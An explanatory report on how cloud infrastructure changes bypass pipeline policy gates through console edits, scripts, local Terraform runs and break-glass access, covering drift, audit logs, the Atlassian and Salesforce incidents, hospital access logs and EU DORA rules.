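# Out-of-band infrastructure changes and configuration drift: how changes bypass pipeline policy gates

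## What does it mean for a change to bypass a policy gate?

Many organisations rent servers, networks and databases from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They often describe these resources and their access permissions in text files, keep the files under version control, and use a tool to create the resources from them. This practice, called infrastructure as code, lets them check a change before it happens. A policy gate is a check in an automated pipeline that compares a proposed change with written rules, such as a rule against exposing databases to the internet, and stops the pipeline if the change breaks one.

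The provider, however, accepts changes from anyone with sufficient credentials. An engineer can sign in to the provider's web console and edit a live firewall by hand, and a script or an AI agent with the right keys can do the same. Such a change bypasses the policy gate because the gate never runs. The usual term for this is an out-of-band change, which means any change to live infrastructure that a person or program acting for the organisation makes outside the pipeline.

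### The gated path

The most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool is Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put its market share at 62 per cent, a figure they take from Firefly, a vendor in the same market. They also separate three representations of the same infrastructure, which are easy to confuse:

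- The code describes the resources that the organisation wants.
- The state file is Terraform's own record of the resources it manages and their last known settings.
- The live infrastructure is whatever exists at the provider, which keeps no central list of it. To look up a virtual machine's settings, one must already know that the machine exists.

According to HashiCorp's *State*, the main purpose of the state file is to bind each live object to the code that declares it. An object without this binding is an unmanaged resource, and Terraform does not change it.

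AWS's *Governing infrastructure as code using pattern-based policy as code* describes a typical gated path. An engineer edits the code and opens a pull request, which proposes merging the edit and lets colleagues review it. The pipeline runs quick checks on formatting and syntax, then generates a plan with Terraform.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that, to create a plan, Terraform reads the current settings of the resources it already manages, compares them with the code, and proposes actions that would make the two match, without carrying them out. The pipeline saves the plan and converts it to JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.

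The policy gate checks that JSON file, which lists each resource Terraform would touch, the action it would take (create, update or delete) and the settings before and after. Each rule is a short program that searches the list, and a common engine for running rules is the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA). The example rule in OPA's *Terraform* adds 1 point for creating a server, 10 for creating a group of automatically scaled servers and 100 for deleting such a group. It approves a plan only if the total is below 30 and the plan does not change access permissions. Some values, such as a new server's network address, do not exist until the provider has created the resource, so no rule can check them at this stage.

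A failed rule does not always stop the change. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, an advisory rule only produces a warning, while a mandatory rule halts the run. HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results* also describes rules that a user with a special permission may override. An override differs from a bypass because the gate has examined the change and an authorized person has accepted the failure. AWS advises teams to begin in advisory mode, so a pipeline can have a policy check for some time before that check blocks anything.

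Once reviewers have approved the change, the pipeline runs the apply step. Terraform carries out the plan by sending requests to the provider and records the results in the state file. HashiCorp warns that if the live system changes after a preview, the actual effect can differ from what the preview showed. A pipeline that computes a new plan at this step, instead of applying the saved plan that the gate checked, may therefore make changes that were never approved.

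HashiCorp now recommends its own rule language, Terraform policy, over OPA. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* notes that Terraform policy rules can also run before Terraform downloads any components and after the apply step, when the missing values are known. The check after apply reports violations but cannot block them. Whichever language a team picks, the rules run as part of a Terraform run, so a change made without one does not trigger them.

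### Many routes, one interface

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides a cloud service into two parts. The data plane does the service's everyday work, such as running a server or reading from a disk. The control plane provides the administrative interfaces (APIs) for creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources. Every administrative change goes through these APIs, whether it starts as a click in the web console, a typed command, a script that uses the provider's software library, or a Terraform apply. Yang and colleagues build their whole system on this fact, because it lets them observe every kind of change from one place.

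Microsoft describes the same arrangement for its Azure cloud. A component called Resource Manager receives requests from Terraform and all the other tools, identifies the caller, checks that the caller has permission, and forwards the request to the relevant service.

A gate in the pipeline therefore checks only the changes that reach the API through the pipeline. The provider checks every API request for permission, and an organisation can add rules at that level that apply to requests from any route, but the pipeline's OPA rules are not among them. AWS states that OPA covers only the stage before deployment and that other services have to protect resources once they exist.

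A change made with Terraform can also bypass the gate. An engineer with direct credentials, meaning keys or roles that work on the API without the pipeline, can run the apply command on a laptop. Terraform then computes a plan and prompts the same engineer to approve it. If the policy check is a step in the pipeline, it doesn't run. HCP Terraform narrows this gap by enforcing its policies on every run in a workspace, including runs started from the command line, but the engineer could still use those credentials to make changes in the console.

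### A database port open to the internet

The example throughout is a firewall for a PostgreSQL database on AWS. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally accepts connections on port 5432. The firewall is an AWS security group, a list of rules that each name a protocol, a range of ports and the addresses allowed to connect. The address range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every address in the older and still common IPv4 system, which in practice means the whole internet.

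Suppose an engineer wants to reach a database from home and adds a rule to the code that allows connections to port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0. The pipeline produces a plan, and the plan contains a new firewall rule. AWS has published an OPA policy for exactly this situation. It treats three ports as sensitive: 22 and 3389, which administrators use for remote login, and 5432. The policy denies a plan when all of the following hold:

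- the plan creates or updates a security group or one of its rules;
- the allowed addresses include 0.0.0.0/0;
- the port range includes a sensitive port, so that opening ports 5000 to 6000 fails just as opening 5432 alone does.

The engineer gets a message that names the resource and the port and advises a narrower address range. If the team enforces the policy, the pipeline stops and the database stays closed. The policy checks only IPv4 addresses, so a rule that opened the port to every address in the newer IPv6 format would pass. AWS tells adopters to decide whether to cover both.

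Now suppose the engineer adds the same rule to the same security group through the console instead. The console sends AWS a request containing the group's identifier, the protocol, the port and the address range. AWS's *authorize-security-group-ingress* documents the equivalent command. AWS checks whether the engineer may add inbound rules to this group. If so, and if the organisation has set no further rules at the API, AWS passes the new rule on to the affected servers "as quickly as possible". OPA does not evaluate the change because no plan was generated.

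The command-line version has a "dry run" option that provides much less information than a plan. It checks whether the caller has permission to add rules but does not evaluate the rule itself. An engineer with permission would get the same result for a rule that allows access from one trusted office address as for one that allows access from the entire internet.

The provider's audit log of API calls still records the change. On AWS this log is CloudTrail, which AWS describes as covering actions from the console, the command line, software libraries and direct API calls. An entry shows who did what to which resource, and when. Every account can search the past 90 days of administrative events without setup, but longer retention requires some configuration. The log helps an investigator afterwards, but it does not prevent the change from opening the port.

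### Why drift is a different thing

Drift is a difference between live infrastructure and its description in code, whatever the cause. Drift and out-of-band changes often occur together, but each also occurs without the other, even though people often use "drift" to mean an out-of-band change.

Terraform does not report every out-of-band change as drift. The makers of driftctl, a drift-detection tool, describe a team whose code allowed connections to port 5432 only from internal addresses. To fix a customer's problem quickly, one member used the console to allow connections from the company's office address as well, then forgot to remove the rule. Although the team ran a scheduled plan over all its infrastructure and an apply after every merge, Terraform reported nothing to change for months. The rule was discovered when a security auditor, working from inside the company's networks, got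 into the customer databases.

Terraform didn't report the office rule as drift because of how the team had written its code. The team had declared the security group and the firewall rule as separate resources, and Terraform found both as declared. The office rule was a third resource that wasn't in the code, so Terraform didn't manage it. Terraform copied the new rule into the state file, among the group's recorded settings, without alerting anyone. If the team had listed its rules inside the group's definition, the next plan would have shown the extra address and proposed removing it.

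The driftctl story is old, promotes a product, and doesn't name the team. But the demonstration includes Terraform's output for both coding styles, so the evidence for the mechanism doesn't depend on the anecdote. Yang and colleagues also say that Terraform can detect changes to resources it manages but cannot discover new resources.

Drift can also occur without anyone bypassing the gate. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIVA* that bugs in the code, in Terraform's plugins or in the provider's API can leave resources half-created, sometimes without an error message. For instance, a virtual machine may start without its proper security group. This could happen even if the engineer followed every step of the gated path and the gate approved a safe plan. Automated software updates can also make the live machine differ from the code later on.

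Some out-of-band changes leave no lasting difference between the code and the live settings. An engineer who opens the database port for an hour and then closes it has exposed the database, but a comparison that evening will show no difference. If someone applies a change from a laptop and merges the matching code the next day, a comparison after the merge will also show no difference.

This makes drift a poor count of bypasses. A scan for drift will include failed deployments and automatic updates, which are not bypasses, and miss temporary changes and many unmanaged resources, which may be. A drift count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of bypasses. Definitions of drift also vary, so two surveys of how common it is could be measuring different things. Yang and colleagues use the word for changes made outside infrastructure-as-code tools, including newly created resources.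 Abuzakuk and colleagues include deployment bugs. AWS's *From clickops to governed IaC* measures drift against a template, its term for the code that describes a resource, and notes that a resource created by hand has no template for comparison.

The distinction also affects where an investigator should look. Comparing the code with live settings can reveal that they disagree, but not who caused the disagreement or by what route. The audit log is better suited to that because every route ends in an API call, though Yang and colleagues describe these logs as verbose and noisy, with events out of order and resources that someone created and soon deleted. Each CloudTrail entry has a field that, according to AWS, identifies the agent behind the request, such as the console or the command-line tool. That field helps to identify console edits, but it is less useful for telling Terraform in the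 pipeline from Terraform on a laptop, since the software is the same. The investigator needs the caller's identity for that, and it settles the matter only if the pipeline has credentials that nobody else can use.

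## By which routes do changes bypass the pipeline, and why do people use them?

Changes bypass the pipeline by five main routes: edits in the web console, single commands typed at a terminal, scripts, an infrastructure-as-code tool run from a laptop, and other automation such as autoscalers and vendors' software. The routes differ in who holds the credential, whether anyone reviews the change, and how easily an investigator can trace it to a person.

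AWS issues credentials in two main forms. An Identity and Access Management (IAM) user has a password, an access key for programs, or both, and these work until someone revokes or replaces them. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session, using temporary credentials. In companies with single sign-on, employees log in with their work account and then take on a role.

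Every route leaves an entry in the audit log, but AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists no field for the reason for a change or for a code review that approved it. An investigator can learn from the log when someone opened port 5432 and with which credential, but not why. Yang and colleagues describe engineers searching code, tickets and logs to find the reason.

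### Console edits and single commands

An engineer signs in to the AWS console, either as an IAM user or through a role, and changes a setting in a form. AWS checks the engineer's permissions, but no colleague has to see the change. The log entry shows that the change was made through the console.

The credential determines how clearly the log entry identifies the person. For an IAM user, the entry contains the user's name. For a role, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, it contains the role's name and a session name supplied when the session began. If twenty engineers share an administrator role, the role's name doesn't show which of them made a change. Administrators can require people to specify their identity when they take on a role, and AWS then includes that identity in the log entries for their actions in that role.

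An engineer who types a command at a terminal usually uses a credential on their own computer, either an access key or a temporary session. The log entry includes the command-line tool's name and version, and often the operating system.

### Scripts with direct credentials

A script can make hundreds of calls without anyone looking at each one. It may use the credentials of the engineer who starts it or its own, such as a key stored on a server. If it uses its own, the log records the key or role but not necessarily the person who started the script. The log's software field typically contains the name of a programming library, such as AWS's library for Java.

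Some teams review scripts as carefully as any other software, but some scripts have only ever had one reader. Even a careful review may cover only the code, but a script's effects also depend on its input, such as a list of resources to delete.

### Terraform on a laptop

An engineer who runs Terraform on a laptop uses personal credentials or a copy of the pipeline's, and may be the only person who reads the plan. Terraform records the result in the state file as it would after a pipeline run, so a reviewer can't tell from the state file alone that the change skipped the gate.

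Whether this route bypasses policy checks depends on which of HCP Terraform's three execution modes the workspace uses. In remote mode, the run takes place on HashiCorp's machines even if an engineer starts it from a laptop, and HashiCorp's *The CLI-driven remote run workflow* confirms that the organisation's policies apply. In agent mode, HCP Terraform still manages the run, but a program on the organisation's own network carries it out. In local mode, the run takes place on the laptop and HCP Terraform only stores the state file. HashiCorp's *Remote operations* lists policy enforcement among the features that local mode lacks. Someone with permission to change a workspace's mode can therefore remove the gate without editing any policy.

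Firefly's *The Agentic Era Widened IaC's Maturity Gap* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of teams in the company's survey deployed infrastructure code through general-purpose pipelines such as GitHub Actions. Firefly sells an alternative to these pipelines. Deploying the code from a laptop skips any policy checks in such a pipeline.

There is little data on how many people run Terraform by hand. Firefly's *The Maturing State of Infrastructure as Code in 2025* reports about 30 per cent, based on a 2024 survey of more than 350 people. That figure is now old, and it doesn't directly measure bypasses, because some of those teams may have had no policy gate to bypass and others may have started remote runs by hand.

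Providers discourage running Terraform locally for real deployments but expect it during development. Google Cloud, for example, recommends running Terraform through an automated pipeline. It also tells developers testing changes locally to get credentials by signing in, rather than by downloading keys for a service account, which is an identity meant for programs.

### Autoscalers and outside vendors

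An autoscaler adds servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. It acts through a role in the customer's account, without anyone approving each action. The log records which AWS service made a request, so these changes are easy to separate from human ones.

Abuzakuk and colleagues list both automated scaling and manual hotfixes as sources of changes outside the code, but of the two, only scaling works within limits that a policy gate can check beforehand. A team can write the minimum and maximum number of servers into its code, where the gate can check them, and the autoscaler then stays within that range.

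Undoing automated changes can also cause harm. Google Cloud manages some access permissions itself, but certain Terraform resources treat the code as the complete list of permissions and remove all others on the next run. Google Cloud's *Working with resources* warns that this can delete the permissions Google Cloud manages and disrupt services that depend on them. In *How Drift Detection Helps Maintain a Secure Infrastructure*, HashiCorp's chief information security officer names two other sources of drift: updates to the provider's own systems, and resources that appear as a side effect of creating others.

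Vendors outside the organisation can also make changes. A company that buys a monitoring or cost-management product may let the vendor assume a role in its cloud account. The vendor's changes then go through its own review process, if it has one, rather than the customer's. The customer's log shows that another AWS account assumed the role. With temporary delegated access, a newer arrangement, AWS adds the vendor's account number to each log entry.

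Datadog (2024), which sells monitoring and security software, found that 10 per cent of third-party integrations had permissions that would let the vendor read all the data in an AWS account or take over the account. The figure includes both kinds of access, so the share that could take over an account and change its infrastructure may be smaller.

### Why engineers leave the pipeline

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider that they do not name. They report three typical situations in which engineers make valid changes outside the pipeline:

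- **Incident response.** Engineers need to fix a production problem immediately, so they use faster tools that call the API directly. One example is AWS Systems Manager Automation, which runs prepared sequences of actions. Some organisations have special emergency access for this purpose.
- **Performance tuning.** Finding the best value for a setting, such as how quickly a service should scale, takes many attempts. Through the pipeline, every attempt means editing and deploying code. In a dashboard, it takes a click.
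- **Debugging.** Engineers investigating a live system turn on extra logging or create temporary dashboards. Infrastructure as code offers little support for this, so they set these up through the console or the API.

In all three situations, drift follows if nobody copies the change back into the code. The team that maintains the code may not know that a change happened, or whether a new resource is temporary.

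If the interviews are representative, most people who bypass the gate are trying to save time, and losing the policy check is a side effect. None of the three reasons is a wish to avoid a policy, but engineers may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they were dodging a rule. Yang and colleagues give no counts for the three situations, so it is unclear from the interviews which is the most common.

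Calling the API directly can save a lot of time. Yang and colleagues give the example of adding a tag, a short label, to a server. This takes one API call containing the server's identifier and the tag. To make the same change in code, the engineer first has to find the module, or reusable block of code, that describes the server, which can be difficult in a large project. One block may also describe many servers. In an example from the same paper, a single block creates as many servers as a variable specifies, so tagging just one of them would mean adding a special case. The engineer then opens a pull request and waits for a colleague's review, the plan, the policy check, and finally the apply step.

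The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's research programme on software delivery, draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to a summary in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, only 9.4 per cent of teams typically get a change from commit to production in under an hour, and 43.5 per cent take more than a week. These figures are self-reported and cover software in general, and a team may be able to speed up an urgent fix. Still, an engineer whose changes normally take a week has an obvious reason to open the console during an outage.

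### How a script deleted 883 Atlassian sites

On 5 April 2022, a script at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites by mistake. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products. The deletions cut off 775 customers. Some were without access for up to 14 days because Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had no process for restoring hundreds.

Atlassian (2022) published a detailed review of the accident. The company wanted to remove an old app, Insight, from the sites that still had it, and its engineers used an existing script. The team requesting the deletion was supposed to supply the ID of each copy of the app but supplied the IDs of the whole sites instead. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever the ID referred to.

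The script called Atlassian's own API, not the cloud provider's, and the review does not describe the credential it used. The case is nevertheless a useful example of the script route, because the script could delete live resources directly and had passed several checks:

- Colleagues had reviewed it, but they concentrated on which API function it called and how. They did not check the IDs.
- Engineers had tested it in a staging environment, a separate system for trying out changes. The IDs did not exist there, so the test could not reveal that they were wrong.
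- Engineers had first run it on 30 live sites, and it worked correctly. However, they had obtained the IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding, so that run used the right kind.

All three checks tested the code, and the code worked as intended. The error was in the list of IDs, and several protections that might have caught it or limited the damage were missing:

- Neither the script nor the API checked that each ID belonged to an app, and the API gave no warning before deleting a site.
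- The deletions took effect immediately, with no waiting period. The script did have a recoverable mode, which only marked data for deletion. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022), Atlassian attributed the accident to the wrong mode as well as the wrong IDs.
- Monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script started. The script ran for another 15 minutes, and Atlassian did not connect the report to the script until 52 minutes after it had finished.

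A preview like a Terraform plan would have addressed the central problem by listing 883 entire sites marked for deletion. The list would have been hard to mistake for one of old apps, and a simple rule could have rejected the plan automatically.

Atlassian's main remedies restricted deletion itself. It immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing a 14-day delay, during which a customer could ask for a suspended site back. Limits like these can protect a site even when a reviewer misses an error in a script.

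### How widely available direct credentials are

People can use these routes only if they have direct credentials, and many organisations have old credentials that still work. The best recent figures come from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which analysed thousands of organisations, mostly using data from September 2026. The organisations were all Datadog customers, so they may not be typical of cloud users.

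| Measure | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities with an active key more than three years old | 30% | about 29% | about 13% |
| Organisations whose GitHub Actions pipelines use long-lived keys | 46% | 78% | 95% |

The first row covers only identities that have at least one active key: IAM users on AWS, service accounts on Google Cloud and registered applications in Microsoft's Entra ID. Since 2023 the share has risen from 20 per cent on AWS and from about 17 per cent on Google Cloud. At Microsoft it has fallen since 2024. An old key isn't necessarily a route around the gate, because it may only let its holder read data, or everyone may have forgotten it. But anyone who finds a key that allows changes can make them.

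The second row concerns the gated path itself, because a pipeline needs credentials to carry out approved changes. Datadog notes that these usually come with broad permissions. It is safer for the pipeline to prove its identity to the provider on each run and receive short-lived credentials. On AWS, 54 per cent of organisations using GitHub Actions rely exclusively on this method, up from 37 per cent in 2024. The others still use long-lived keys for at least some of their pipelines. Someone who copies such a key can run Terraform from a laptop under the pipeline's identity, and an investigator would then need other clues in the log, such as the network address, to tell the difference.

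Datadog also found that in 37 per cent of organisations, at least some people signed in to the AWS console as IAM users, down from 45 per cent in 2024. The other 63 per cent used only single sign-on or similar methods, which give people temporary credentials. This reduces the risk that a stolen or forgotten password will work years later, but it does not stop people from making changes in the console. An engineer with permission to edit firewalls can still open port 5432 by hand.

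## How does emergency break-glass access work, and does it stay rare?

Some organisations keep a route around the pipeline for emergencies, called break-glass access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. It gives a few people powerful permissions without the normal approval and leaves a record for someone to review later. Break-glass access is well established in hospitals, where a doctor may need an unconscious patient's records at once. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the doctor normally has to state a reason, the system logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

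Hospitals also provide the best measurements of how often people use break-glass access. In Norwegian hospitals, use of the strict emergency procedure stayed rare, but staff used a milder exception thousands of times a month.

### An emergency change, step by step

Suppose a faulty merge deletes the firewall rule that lets a company's application reach its PostgreSQL database on port 5432, and the application stops working. The engineer on call knows how to fix it, but the pipeline is also down.

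Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, recommend a design for such cases. The three work for or advise AlienGiraffe AI, and their paper promotes an alternative to permanent permissions. Under their design, the repair would go like this:

1. The engineer signs in to an emergency account, which has no permissions of its own and can only request temporary ones.
2. Several authorised colleagues approve the request.
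3. The system grants the permissions for a short, preset period and immediately sends the security team a high-priority alert.
4. The engineer puts the firewall rule back through the console, and the audit log records each action.
5. The permissions expire automatically.

On AWS, the temporary permissions can take the form of a role, provided that each session carries the engineer's name.

The colleagues in step 2 decide whether the engineer may have access. They don't see a plan, so they can't catch a mistyped address range that opens the port to the whole internet.

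The review after break-glass access may be the first time anyone compares the change with the organisation's policies. In a useful review, the reviewer checks whether there really was an emergency, whether every action in the session served the repair, and whether the new settings break a rule the pipeline gate would have enforced. The reviewer needs both the log and the engineer's stated reason to do this.

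Someone also has to add the change to the code through an ordinary pull request, which finally takes it through the gate. In this example, the faulty merge removed the rule from the code too. If the team lists its firewall rules inside the security group's definition, the next pipeline run will delete the repaired rule and take the application down again.

### Permanent accounts and access on request

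The older arrangement is a permanent emergency account, whose password the organisation keeps in a safe or a digital vault. It differs from the newer design mainly in that it keeps full administrator rights between emergencies.

| | Permanent emergency account | Access on request |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions between emergencies | Full | None |
| Approval when the emergency comes | None, beyond getting the password | Several colleagues |
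| End of access | When someone changes the password | Automatic, after a preset period |
| What a thief could do with the credential | Change anything immediately | Request access and trigger an alert if it is granted |
| Likely problem during an outage | The password is missing or out of date | The approvers or the approval system can't be reached |

Break-glass access exists because a policy gate can fail or be too slow. The gate depends on the service that hosts the code, the machines that run the pipeline, and the credentials that connect them to the provider. An outage can affect any of them. Even a working pipeline may take too long, as the delivery times in the DORA survey suggest.

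An emergency change can also keep a service running until engineers finish the final repair. Network Optix's *Cloud Intermittent Issues* (2026) describes two emergency changes during an incident in May 2026. The first added capacity and spread work more evenly across the company's systems so they could handle the load while engineers worked on the underlying routing fault. Waiting for a complete, fully reviewed fix would have left customers with unreliable service.

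Bistolfi and colleagues accept that emergencies need special access but call permanent privileges for this purpose "fundamentally flawed", mainly because whoever steals such a credential gets everything it allows, with no further steps. This argument is sound, but their evidence is weaker. They say the attacker in a breach at Microsoft used "exactly this type of elevated access", but by their own description the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated privileges over time. That shows the danger of forgotten permissions in general. A closely watched emergency account, with an alert on every sign-in, might have fared better.

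Access on request can fail when the company's sign-in system is down, because the engineer may be unable to request access and the approvers may be unable to respond. An organisation can keep one permanent account for that situation alone, but this retains some of the risk that access on request removes.

### What hospital access logs show

Norwegian hospital record systems have two kinds of exception. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control for patient records, describes both as they work in DIPS, a widely used Norwegian system:

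- **Emergency access**, known as "blue light", is for situations such as a patient's life being in danger. The user has to type a reason and can then see almost all of the patient's medical data. Norway's code of conduct for information security in health care requires hospitals to follow up every use as a deviation from normal practice.
- **The general exception**, known as "green light", is for legitimate work that the normal access rules failed to anticipate. The user picks a reason from a list, and access lasts one day unless the user changes the period.

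Each has its own log. Some other systems add more steps to emergency access, such as retyping a password or making a new request for each part of the record.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also found that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and most of the recorded reasons were either standard choices from a list or too vague to help.

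Hystad reports the counts from Rostad's later doctoral thesis, which covered eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times, a ratio of about 800 to one.

The percentages given with these counts are less reliable. Hystad gives the general exception as 17 per cent of all record openings and emergency access as 0.07 per cent. The first figure implies a total of about 318,000 openings and the second about 96,000, so they can't both be shares of the same total. The 0.07 per cent may be a share of patients' records instead, as staff would have opened several of those more than once.

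*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) also gives Norwegian figures. It reports that staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation, meaning that they granted themselves access when they needed it, and that about 45 per cent of users did so. These numbers come from Rostad and Edsberg, and 54,096 is about half of 100,000, so the three publications probably describe the same logs and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

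Hystad's own data come from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, which had about 6,600 users. In 2012 it had introduced a newer access system meant to tie access more closely to decisions about each patient's treatment. In August and September 2013, staff used exceptions 33,577 times, and only 180 of those uses were emergency access. The most common reason, with 10,031 uses, was internal control or quality assurance. Over the two months, secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each and senior doctors about 8. Most of these uses look like office work that the normal rules didn't cover.

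In Hystad's survey, hospital staff ranked the lack of suitable automatic access rules as the biggest problem, closely followed by the lack of suitable reasons on the list. They also worried that users could pick the wrong reason. An earlier project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, had found that a third of the most frequent users did not choose a reason deliberately. A reviewer therefore can't be sure that a logged reason such as "quality assurance" is true.

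The number of look-ups makes review harder still. Rikshospitalet's staff made more than a million in October 2010 alone. Hospitals mainly checked the logs when a patient asked or was well known, or through spot checks. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, software scored about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them especially high scores. Managers followed up 29. Software can cut a log to a length people can read, but these numbers don't measure how much misuse it missed.

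Logging can also discourage proper use. In a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers that Hystad cites, 5.1 per cent had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. An engineer who expects to be blamed for using emergency access might hesitate to use it during an outage.

### How far the hospital findings apply to infrastructure

The hospital percentages can't serve as estimates for cloud infrastructure. Thousands of hospital staff need the records of different patients every day, but far fewer people need to change a firewall. Hospitals also prefer to grant access when in doubt. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that in a crisis a clinician's need for information takes precedence over privacy. Hystad notes that most other safety-critical systems refuse access by default in case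 of doubt.

An emergency firewall change should be easier to review than a look at a patient's file, because it usually leaves a setting that a reviewer can inspect and reverse. Nobody can undo a look at a file, and it leaves no trace outside the log. But a bad firewall change can stop a service for every customer within minutes, long before any review.

The reason for the heavy use is more likely to apply to both hospitals and infrastructure. Hospital staff used exceptions because the normal rules did not fit ordinary work. Engineers interviewed by Yang and colleagues bypassed the pipeline for similar reasons when they tuned performance or debugged a live system. If break-glass access is the only practical way to do such work, people will probably use it outside emergencies too. In the Norwegian hospitals, emergency access may have stayed rare partly because staff could use the easier general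 exception for everything else.

Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the logs to reduce the need for exceptions. Where staff had given informative reasons, these showed which legitimate tasks the access rules should have allowed. An infrastructure team could use its emergency log the same way. If engineers keep using emergency access to change the same scaling limit, the team could build a faster gated route for that setting.

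### Salesforce's emergency fix without an emergency

On 11 May 2021, a change to Salesforce's network made most of its business software unavailable worldwide. ServiceMax, whose customers were affected, posted its first notice at 22:00 UTC. Salesforce gave the all-clear at 02:20 UTC, more than four hours later, according to an update from Salesforce that ServiceMax (2021) relayed.

The change concerned the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as website addresses into the numeric addresses computers use. iTnews' *Failed DNS server restarts caused Salesforce outage* summarises Salesforce's final root-cause analysis. An engineer preparing for maintenance wanted to connect name look-ups between an Australian data centre and a new environment, and used a script that had worked without trouble for three years.

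This time the script failed because of a timing problem. It was supposed to restart each DNS server program with the new settings. While running, the program keeps a file containing its process number, which it deletes when it shuts down properly. The script didn't wait long enough for the program to delete this file, so the start-up routine found it, treated the program as already running, and quit. Because the script had sent the change to data centres around the world, many DNS servers stayed down at once. Engineers had to restore the service by hand, one data centre at a time.

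Salesforce had an Emergency Break Fix procedure for urgent changes that prevent or remedy a serious incident. *Subverting the process* (2021), a post by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein on the blog Surfing Complexity, quotes the company's account of an engineer who used the procedure improperly, when no serious incident was occurring or imminent. The change therefore skipped the extensive review that a standard change would have received and the usual staged rollout. Salesforce wrote that the engineer had "subverted the known policy" and that it had taken disciplinary action.

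Skipping the staged rollout probably mattered more than skipping the review. A reviewer might well have approved the change, because the script was familiar and had worked for three years. If Salesforce had tried the change in one data centre first, it would probably have seen the restarts fail there while the other data centres kept running.

The emergency procedure was a rule about how to make changes, and the published account doesn't describe a special cloud credential like the one in the port 5432 example. But the procedure had the same weakness, because an engineer could declare an emergency when there wasn't one. The contributing factors Salesforce listed included insufficient guardrails to enforce its change process and a lack of safe automation for DNS changes. Salesforce stopped all DNS changes across the company for a time and removed the script.

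Hochstein objects that Salesforce gave no indication of why the engineer chose the emergency route. Engineers may have commonly used it for non-emergencies, or this engineer may have been under unusual time pressure, and each would call for a different remedy. Disciplining one person does little to change a common practice, and it may teach others to describe their reasons more carefully rather than use the slower process. A reader commenting on the post argues that Salesforce should instead make the safer procedure the simpler one.

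After an outage on 18 November 2025 that involved a faulty data file, Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, made its safeguards for configuration changes easier to use. Its engineers could already introduce these changes in stages, but doing so took considerable effort from each team, and teams did it inconsistently. The company then built Snapstone, a system that by default introduces such changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses any that cause trouble. Because this takes no extra work, an engineer in a hurry has less reason to avoid it.

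### What EU rules require after an emergency change

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union have legal duties in this area under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of the same name). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements.

Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms must verify that a change meets their security requirements, and the people who approve changes must be independent of those who request and carry them out. For emergency changes, including temporary workarounds, firms need procedures that provide "adequate safeguards" and procedures to document, reassess and approve each one after it is made.

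Article 21 requires firms to grant emergency access according to need or case by case, and to withdraw it without undue delay when it is no longer necessary. Users must be identifiable at all times, and firms must limit shared accounts as far as possible. A permanent emergency account with a shared password would be hard to reconcile with these provisions, though the regulation doesn't ban shared accounts outright. Article 12 requires firms to log access and changes, protect those logs against tampering, and have a way to detect when logging fails.

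Article 17 sets no deadline for the later approval and does not define an emergency, so a firm with a loose definition could send many ordinary changes through the faster procedure. It also doesn't require firms to limit the number of emergency changes. If that number grows as exceptions did in the Norwegian hospitals, the later approval could become a formality.

The article also doesn't cover infrastructure code. A bank could document and approve the repaired firewall rule for port 5432 but never add it to the code, and the next pipeline run could then delete the rule.

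## How often do real infrastructure changes skip the gated path?

No published study appears to measure what share of cloud infrastructure changes bypass the pipeline. The best related figure comes from Datadog, which reported in 2024 and again in 2025 that at least 38 per cent of organisations on AWS made changes by hand in the console. Because Datadog counted organisations, not changes, the share of changes made by hand could be 5 in 100,000 or more than a third.

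### Two measures of frequency

A write call is an API request that creates, changes or deletes something, as opposed to one that only reads. For any period, the share of changes that bypass the pipeline is:

b = out-of-band write calls / all write calls

The other measure is the share of organisations that made at least one out-of-band change in the period. Suppose two companies each make 10,000 write calls in a month. The first makes one of them in the console, and the second makes 4,000 there. Their values of b are 0.01 per cent and 40 per cent, but both companies count equally in this measure.

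A security team needs to know the share of changes that bypass the policy gate to work out how much the gate checks. The share of organisations with any such changes only shows how common it is for people to use another route at all.

### Datadog's count of console changes

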